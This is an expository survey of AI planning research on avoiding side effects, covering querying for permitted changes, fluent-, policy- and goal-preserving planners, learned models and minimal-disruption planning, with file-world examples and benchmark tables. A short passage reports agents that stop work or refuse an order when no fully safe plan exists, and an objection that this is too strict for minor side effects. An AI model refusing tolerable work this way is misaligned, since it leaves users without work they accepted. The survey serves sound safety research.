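The agent chooses its questions by minimax regret. A question's regret is how much worse the agent does after asking it than it would have done after asking the best possible question, given what the user permits. The agent doesn't know in advance what the user permits, so it picks the question whose worst-case regret is smallest. *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a shorter paper, reports that this method was faster than a more exhaustive search and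 found better questions than the best known heuristic.

In the original file world, if everything were locked, a request for `disk-low` would fail. The agent could then ask whether it may remove `old.log` from the disk, and a yes would be enough for it to meet the request. Even if the disk had 10,000 recorded facts, the agent could ignore nearly all of them by asking only about those its possible plans would change.

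But permission to change a single feature can be too broad. If the user allows changes to `exists(paper.tex)`, expecting the agent to make a backup first, the agent may delete the paper without making one. The tape constraint avoids this because it joins two facts with "or". A list of changeable features can do the same only if somebody defines a feature such as "the paper survives somewhere" and keeps it locked.

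Some tasks remain impossible no matter what the agent asks. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh later looked for a way for the agent to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, while asking about as few features as possible. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that the agent stops work if it proves that no safe policy exists, much as Weld and Etzioni's safe agent refuses an order. They consider this unsuitable for minor side effects, which a user might prefer to tolerate.

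They also object that an agent can ask only about side effects it already knows to be possible. In their example, a robot pushes a box across a room. Its model includes everything it needs to do this quickly, but not the fact that the box dirties a rug, so it has no reason to ask about the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead let the robot learn a penalty from people's feedback after deployment, or have somebody rearrange the room. With the first method, the robot may soil the rug a few times before it learns to go around it.

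## Planners that minimize side effects

Penalties on change reached classical planning in 2021 with a workshop paper, Klassen and McIlraith's *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*. They compare incomplete goals with two older problems, the frame problem and the qualification problem. The latter is the difficulty of listing everything that has to be true for an action to work. John McCarthy's example was a car that won't start because there is a potato in the tailpipe. In both cases an author leaves most things unstated, and a program has to fill them in sensibly. Researchers had dealt with the frame problem by assuming as little change as possible. Klassen and McIlraith proposed interpreting goals similarly, so that a planner with no better information leaves the world as close as possible to how it was.

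In the full version, published in 2022, Klassen and colleagues write that incomplete goals seem to be "an overlooked topic" in classical planning, and they name the work of Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues on reinforcement learning as their inspiration. Neither version cites Weld and Etzioni, who had addressed the same topic 27 years earlier. Still, "overlooked" fairly describes the years in between, because so few planners ever supported PDDL's safety constraints.

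### Restore applied to every fact

The simplest measure in the 2022 paper is the number of changed facts. A *fluent side effect* of a plan is either of these:

- a fluent that is false at the start and true at the end, although the goal does not ask for it
- a fluent that is true at the start and false at the end.

A plan is *fluent-preserving* if no other plan for the same goal has fewer fluent side effects.

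Minimizing fluent side effects amounts to applying the restore constraint to every fact. If a user of Weld and Etzioni's planner wrote two restore constraints for each fluent, one to keep it true and one to keep it false, a plan would break exactly as many constraints as it has fluent side effects. This is because restore constraints and fluent side effects both concern only the final state and exempt changes that the goal requires. Unlike the two-phase planner of 1994, a fluent-preserving planner compares whole plans by the number of broken constraints, as it would with one PDDL3 preference per fact.

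Klassen and colleagues note that Amodei and colleagues' objection to using the initial state as a baseline is weaker here, because classical planning assumes that only the agent makes changes.

To find fluent-preserving plans, they translate the problem into one that any cost-minimizing planner can solve. The translation adapts a 2009 method by Emil Keyder and Hector Geffner for soft goals, which a planner should achieve if it can. It works as follows:

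1. The original actions cost nothing, and the planner can use them only until it declares the job finished.
2. A new action, *end*, declares the job finished. It requires the user's goal to be true.
3. Each fluent outside the goal gets two checking actions, which the planner can use only after *end*. One requires the fluent to have its initial value and costs 0. The other requires it to have changed and costs 1.
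4. The new goal is to have checked every fluent.

The original file world, with `disk-low` as the goal, has eight fluents to check. If the planner deletes `old.log`, the translated plan consists of `rm(old.log)`, *end* and eight checks. Seven of the checks have cost 0, and the one for `exists(old.log)` has cost 1. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the lowest-cost translated plans correspond exactly to the fluent-preserving plans. The eight checks can be ordered in 40,320 equally good ways, so the paper also fixes a single order to keep the planner from exploring the rest.

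Because the original actions have zero cost, a fifty-step plan with one side effect ranks above a one-step plan with two. As with any unweighted count of changes, deleting `paper.tex` counts the same as deleting `old.log`.

### Changes that disappear before the end

A measure of the final state misses whatever happens along the way. Klassen and McIlraith give the example of a shopper who unlocks and opens the front door, leaves it open for the whole trip, and locks it again on returning. The final state is the same as if the door had stayed locked, but anybody could have walked in. They therefore define a second measure, which adds up the distance from the initial state *W*₀ after every action:

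*d*(*W*₁, *W*₀) + *d*(*W*₂, *W*₀) + … + *d*(*W*ₙ, *W*₀).

If *d* counts changed facts, this is a soft dont-disturb constraint, since it applies to every state of the plan but penalizes changes instead of forbidding them. Suppose `paper.tex` starts out compressed, and the user wants it printed and archived to tape. If the planner uncompresses the file, archives it, prints it and compresses it again, the file is uncompressed in three states. If the planner archives the file before uncompressing it, the file is uncompressed in only two. A dont-disturb constraint on `compressed(f)` would forbid both plans.

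Used alone, the measure can favor a plan that leaves side effects in place over one that undoes them, a problem Klassen and McIlraith don't mention. Suppose the user only wants the paper printed, and *d* ignores the facts in the goal. Uncompressing and printing the file scores 1 + 1 = 2. Compressing it afterwards adds 0, so the plan that cleans up also scores 2. If the clean-up took two steps, the plan without it would score better, because the world would still differ from the initial state after the first step. Klassen and McIlraith suggest using the measure either by itself or to choose among plans whose final states are equally good. Only the second use avoids this problem. They left computing the measure to future work, and the 2022 paper omits it.

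The preliminary report also distinguishes necessary side effects, which occur in every plan for the goal, from discretionary ones, which depend on the plan. Necessary side effects are closely related to *landmarks*, conditions that are true at some point in every successful plan. Many planners already compute landmarks to guide their search. Klassen and McIlraith suggest that the agent might not pursue a goal if one of its landmarks is an unsafe change. For example, if the disk held only `paper.tex`, the landmark "`paper.tex` is not on the disk" would show that `disk-low` requires deleting the file. If the user had forbidden that deletion, the agent could then refuse the request without trying every plan.

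### Effects on whoever acts next

Counting changed facts does not separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Klassen and colleagues observe that whether a side effect is harmful often depends on who is affected. Keeping a screwdriver after finishing a job is convenient for a robot but a nuisance for everyone else who needs one. The researchers propose measuring how much a plan interferes with what other agents can do.

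Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure the acting agent's own abilities, so they can miss side effects on other agents. For example, a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf can still reach it later, but a shorter agent cannot.

In Klassen and colleagues' setting, several agents share a world, and each has its own set of actions. One agent carries out a plan for its goal. Afterwards some agent, possibly the same one, gets to act. They compare this to housemates who each cook dinner alone and should leave the kitchen usable for whoever comes next. They define two kinds of harm:

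- A *goal side effect* occurs if another agent could have reached some goal from the initial state but has no way to reach it from the final state.
- A *policy side effect* occurs if another agent could have reached its goal by following a particular policy and now cannot do so with that policy, even if some other way remains.

A plan that blocks a goal also blocks every policy that would have reached it, but blocking a policy need not block the goal.

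To see the difference in the file world, add the action `recover(f)`, which copies a file from tape back to the disk. Suppose the paper's author may want to print `paper.tex` next, and an administrator may want to print `old.log`. Each expects to need only the `print` command, but can also use `recover`. The agent's goal is again `disk-low`:

| Plan | Changed facts outside the goal | Blocked policies | Blocked goals |
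|---|---|---|---|
| `rm(paper.tex)` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `rm(old.log)` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `archive(paper.tex)`, `rm(paper.tex)` | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last column separates the plan that loses the paper from the two safe plans, as the 1994 tape constraint does. All three plans block a policy, because each removes a file somebody expected to find on the disk. Blocking a policy matters if the other agents can't change their plans, or if replanning takes them a lot of effort.

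The designer lists the agents and goals (or policies) to protect, with a weight for each. A plan's score is the total weight of the goals it blocks, and a *goal-preserving* plan has the lowest possible score. If each weight is the probability that a certain agent will act next and have a certain goal, a goal-preserving plan minimizes the chance of blocking the next agent's goal. The weights can also express how important it is to leave people free to choose their goals, even ones they will probably never pursue.

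So the designer still writes a list, but of things people may want to do. If the list in the file world included only the administrator's goal, deleting the paper would score zero. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot that preserves the listed goals could disrupt the world further and block goals that nobody listed. Someone could also reverse the method to compute plans that deliberately restrict what others can do.

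### Simulating the other agents

For policy side effects, Klassen and colleagues represent each policy by an ordinary plan. In any state, the policy uses the shortest final part of the plan that reaches the goal from there. For example, if someone plans to uncompress a file and then print it, but the agent has already uncompressed it, they can go straight to printing. In the preliminary report, a plan had to work exactly as written. Since `uncompress` requires a compressed file, the agent's help would have counted as harm.

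The translation uses regression to compute what must be true for each final part of the plan to succeed. Once the acting agent has achieved its own goal, the planner can check off a policy without penalty if any of these conditions is true. Otherwise, checking it off adds a penalty equal to the policy's weight.

Goal side effects are harder, because the planner has to find out whether any plan would let another agent reach its goal. To do this, it includes the other agent's actions in its own search. Once the user's goal is true, an action called *clone* saves a copy of every fluent. For each goal on the list, the planner then resets the world to the saved copy and can use that agent's actions to try to reach the goal. If the attempt succeeds, the planner can apply a check action with zero cost. Otherwise, the check's cost is the goal's weight. The translated plan starts with the actions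 for the user's goal, which the real agent carries out, and continues with imaginary plans for the other agents, which it doesn't.

The preliminary version kept a separate copy of the world for each listed goal and updated all the copies in parallel. With two goals, the original file world would need 27 fluents, plus some for bookkeeping. The version with *clone* needs 18, and this number does not grow as the designer adds goals.

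Because the world is reset before each attempt, the planner considers each goal separately. Suppose a kitchen contains three eggs, two housemates each want one for dinner, and the agent can cook with one egg or two. If it uses two, either housemate can still have an egg, so neither goal is blocked, but they can't both have one. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are "somewhat myopic" because they don't account for sequences of later goals. The measures also don't cover agents who act at the same time.

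### Oil, paint and crates

Klassen and colleagues tested the three methods in four small domains. In one, called the Canadian wildlife domain, a truck on a grid has to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells.

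The other domains came from planning competitions, and involve aircraft that carry passengers, robots that paint floor tiles, and hoists that store crates. Klassen and colleagues adapted them so that each aircraft, robot or hoist counts as a separate agent. All weights were 1. The results for four of the problems were:

| Problem | Method | Changed facts | Blocked policies | Blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
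| Wildlife | Standard planning | 17 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| | Fluent-preserving | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| | Policy-preserving | – | 1 | – |
| | Goal-preserving | – | – | 1 |
| Floortile-a | Standard planning | 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| | Fluent-preserving | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| | Policy-preserving | – | 0 | – |
| | Goal-preserving | – | – | 0 |
| Floortile-c | Standard planning | 5 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| | Fluent-preserving | 1 | 5 | 0 |
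| | Policy-preserving | – | 1 | – |
| | Goal-preserving | – | – | 0 |
| Storage-c | Standard planning | 14 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 4 |
| | Fluent-preserving | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| | Policy-preserving | – | 3 | – |
| | Goal-preserving | – | – | 0 |

In the wildlife domain, the fluent-preserving plan changed four fewer facts but helped none of the animals. Fluent preservation counts all clean cells equally, so it doesn't favor cleaning the ones on the animals' routes. The goal-preserving plan kept two of the three goals achievable.

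Floortile-a is a stronger warning, because the plan with fewer changes blocked a goal that the standard plan left achievable. Klassen and colleagues don't explain why. In that domain a robot cannot stand on a painted tile, so another robot's job depends heavily on which tiles remain free, and the number of changed facts does not reflect this.

Across ten different problems, not counting two enlarged copies of storage-c, standard planning changed a total of 77 facts and blocked 40 of 52 policies and 6 of 27 goals. Fluent preservation reduced these totals to 50 facts, 33 policies and 4 goals. Policy-preserving plans blocked 11 policies, and goal-preserving plans blocked one goal.

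The last two methods have low totals partly because each planner minimizes the number used to score it. The finding that fluent preservation gave so little protection to goals and policies is more informative. But that comparison covers only ten problems, and Klassen and colleagues chose the domains because agents in them can interfere with each other significantly. They caution that the reductions from fluent preservation "may be anecdotal" and that the numbers depend heavily on the domain.

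Avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as standard planning. These are some of the planning times in seconds:

| Problem | Standard | Fluent-preserving | Policy-preserving | Goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 0.5 | 20.2 | 6.5 | 38.0 |
| Floortile-c | 0.5 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 97.2 |
| Storage-c | 0.4 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| Storage-c with every object tripled | 0.4 | 163.5 | 159.3 | 53.7 |

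The translation itself took up to 18 seconds more on the ten basic problems, and about 50 seconds on the last one.

The extra objects in the last row (copies of everything except the hoists) are irrelevant to the task. Standard planning took no longer with them, but the fluent-preserving planner took 23 times as long. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to protect whatever the goal does not mention, because most of the world is irrelevant to most goals. Goal preservation slowed down much less, but part of the difference may come from the software, since Klassen and colleagues used the LM-Cut planner for most of the problems and LAMA for the goal-preserving translations that needed conditional effects.

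Klassen and McIlraith, with Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and others, also applied the idea to reinforcement learning, studying how an agent's behaviour affects the future rewards of other agents. Two later papers by the three of them, from 2022 and 2023, concern "epistemic" side effects, meaning changes to what agents know or believe. In the file world, for example, if the agent archives the paper and deletes it from the disk, the author can still recover it but may not know that a copy is on tape.

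### Models learned from data

The domains in these tests came from people who knew what the domains were for. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen and colleagues argue that side effects may become a bigger problem once planners use models learned from data instead.

When people write the model as well as the goal, they have to think about what could go wrong. Somebody describing how a robot moves through a room may well think of the vase in its way. People who receive a learned model haven't done this thinking. Learned models could also bring planning to many more untrained users, who expect common sense from a program. Programs may even generate the goals from instructions in ordinary language, which would strengthen that expectation.

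Learned models may make side effects easier to avoid. A hand-written model for moving boxes probably has no fluent for a broken vase, but a general-purpose model learned from data might. A planner that uses the learned model and changes as few fluents as possible could then avoid breaking the vase.

This only works if the learning method records an action's effects beyond those that matter for one task. Klassen and colleagues call for such methods and warn that safety techniques will otherwise be inadequate for learned models. A large vocabulary also makes a plain count of changes less reliable, since the count depends on which facts the model includes.

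The argument is plausible but untested, since it comes from a position paper without experiments. Klassen and colleagues point out that the problems in the International Planning Competition are of little help here, because they assume complete models and complete goals. They propose new benchmarks that would expose unsafe plans, like those researchers had already built for reinforcement learning. They also suggest that an agent carrying out a plan should monitor its side effects as well as whether it can still reach the goal.

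Another of their suggestions draws on a 2012 method for planning with incomplete preferences, in which the planner offers several very different plans and the user picks one. This may prevent harm that the model cannot represent. For example, a user who sees `truncate(paper.tex)` in a proposed plan can reject that plan even if the model has no fluent for the file's contents. However, someone has to read the plans, which may take more effort than people can spare.

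### Plan disruption

In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026) return to counting changed facts, but for a more practical purpose. They have in mind organizations that solve one planning problem after another in the same environment, such as airlines and hospitals, which prefer new staff schedules that differ little from the old ones. They object that the 2022 method minimizes side effects but ignores plan cost, and they want to optimize both.

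They define the *disruption* of a plan π as the number of facts that differ between the initial state *I* and the final state *S*:

*D*(π) = |*I* △ *S*|.

The symbol △ stands for the symmetric difference, the set of facts that are true in exactly one of the two states.

Their example is a truck at location C that has to take a green package from C to A and a blue package from B to C. Two plans of equal cost do this. In the first, the truck fetches the blue package and then delivers the green one. In the second, it delivers the green package and then fetches the blue one:

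| | Green package | Blue package | Truck | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C | B | C | – |
| After the first plan | A | C | A | 6 |
| After the second plan | A | C | C | 4 |

Every move counts as two changes, because one location fact becomes false and another becomes true. The second plan is less disruptive because the truck ends where it started, which is useful if C is its depot. In a problem this small, a user could add the truck's location to the goal. Pozanco and colleagues argue that in larger problems nobody can know in advance which facts can stay the same without making the goal impossible, so it is better to let the planner minimize the changes.

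Disruption also counts the changes that the goal requires, unlike the number of fluent side effects. But every successful plan makes the same goal facts true, so the two measures always differ by the same amount for a given problem. In the truck example the difference is 2. They therefore rank plans identically, and the real novelty is in combining the measure with cost. The planner minimizes

cost of the actions + ω · *D*(π),

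where the weight ω sets how much one changed fact matters.

### An exact count and a running count

Pozanco and colleagues offer two translations into an ordinary cost-minimizing problem. The *lazy* one is almost the same as the fluent-preserving translation of 2022. After reaching the goal, the planner checks every fluent and adds a cost of ω for each one that has changed. The original actions keep their costs. The result is exact, but the side effects are counted only at the end, so the planner may have to backtrack many times.

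The *eager* translation adds no actions or fluents and only raises the cost of existing actions. An action costs an extra ω for each fact it sets to the opposite of its initial value, which gives the planner information about disruption at every step. This can overcount: in a small example with two actions, the eager total is 5 although only three facts differ at the end. One action deletes a fact that is already false, which adds to the total again, and restores a fact deleted earlier, which does not lower the total.

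In the truck example, the eager translation still favours the right plan. If there is a direct road between each pair of locations, driving adds 4ω to the first plan and 3ω to the second.

It does much worse with clean-up. Suppose each action costs 1, and the user wants to print `paper.tex`, which starts out compressed. The totals are:

| Plan | Lazy (exact) | Eager |
|---|---|---|
| `uncompress`, `print` | 2 + 2ω | 2 + 2ω |
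| `uncompress`, `print`, `compress` | 3 + ω | 3 + 2ω |

With the lazy translation, the planner compresses the file again whenever ω is greater than 1. It never does so with the eager translation, however large ω is, because undoing a change adds an action without reducing the penalty. The eager translation is therefore a poor substitute for a restore constraint, since it encourages the planner to avoid side effects but not to undo them.

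### Results on 1,847 tasks

Pozanco and colleagues tested both translations on 1,847 standard benchmark tasks from 66 domains, with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GB per task. The planner had to find an optimal solution. It solved 948 of the original tasks, in which only the cost of the actions matters. The table shows how many translated tasks it solved, and how the resulting plans compared with the cheapest plans for the same original tasks:

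| Translation | ω | Tasks solved | Tasks compared | Less disruption | More disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.001 | 884 | 869 | 109 | 7 |
| Eager | 1 | 893 | 867 | 120 | 11 |
| Eager | 1,000 | 863 | 828 | 154 | 11 |
| Lazy | 0.001 | 138 | 138 | 14 | 0 |
| Lazy | 1 | 123 | 123 | 43 | 0 |
| Lazy | 1,000 | 123 | 123 | 46 | 0 |

The eager translation barely slowed the planner, which solved about fifty of the translated tasks faster than the originals. The lazy translation increased the running time by a factor of 10 to 100,000. With the lazy translation at ω = 1, the planner solved 123 tasks, more than half of them from two domains, and it solved none in most of the 66 domains. Exact minimization is therefore still impractical for most of these benchmarks, at least when the planner has to prove that its plan is optimal. Pozanco and colleagues intend to try planners that look for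 good plans without proving them optimal.

In most of the tasks, the lowest-cost plan was already about as undisruptive as the plans found by taking disruption into account. This is mildly reassuring for ordinary planners, but it may be due more to the benchmarks, which were designed to test how well planners reach goals and may have offered few opportunities to change anything irrelevant.

Some tasks did offer a choice. In one task about scheduling satellite observations, the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 9 and changed 8 facts. With the lazy translation and ω = 1,000, the planner found a plan with a cost of 12 that changed only 3. The second plan is better if avoiding each change is worth more than 0.6 units of cost. Other settings produced plans that changed fewer than 8 facts at no extra cost, so even a tiny weight can help by breaking ties between plans of equal cost.

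### What an equal count misses

Pozanco and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all facts equally. They would like to give each fact a weight, either set by users or learned from example plans that reflect users' preferences. In the file world, a higher weight on `exists(paper.tex)` would break the tie between the two deletions.

But no set of non-negative weights can express the tape constraint. Suppose the log is not there and the planner has to remove the paper to free space. It can delete the paper outright or copy it to tape first. The second plan makes every change the first does and also puts the paper on tape, so it can never have a lower score, and it takes an extra action. The planner therefore deletes the only copy, however much weight the user puts on the paper's existence.

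A weighted count adds up separate facts, but the user cares about a combination of them, namely that the paper is on the disk *or* on tape. A separate fluent for the paper's survival would solve this, but the modeler would have to think of adding it. The 2022 approach based on goal side effects handles this case without such a fluent if the list of goals includes one that needs the paper and the model includes a way to recover it from tape.

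*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the planner's goal to describe a property that should never hold. Any plan the planner finds shows how the world could reach a state with that property. The aim is then to modify the planning problem until no such plan exists. In the file world, the forbidden property would be that `paper.tex` is neither on the disk nor on tape. The planner would return `rm(paper.tex)`, and one repair would be to let `rm` delete only files that have a copy on tape. This approach can express the "or" that a weighted count cannot, but somebody has to write down the property first, as Weld and Etzioni's users did.
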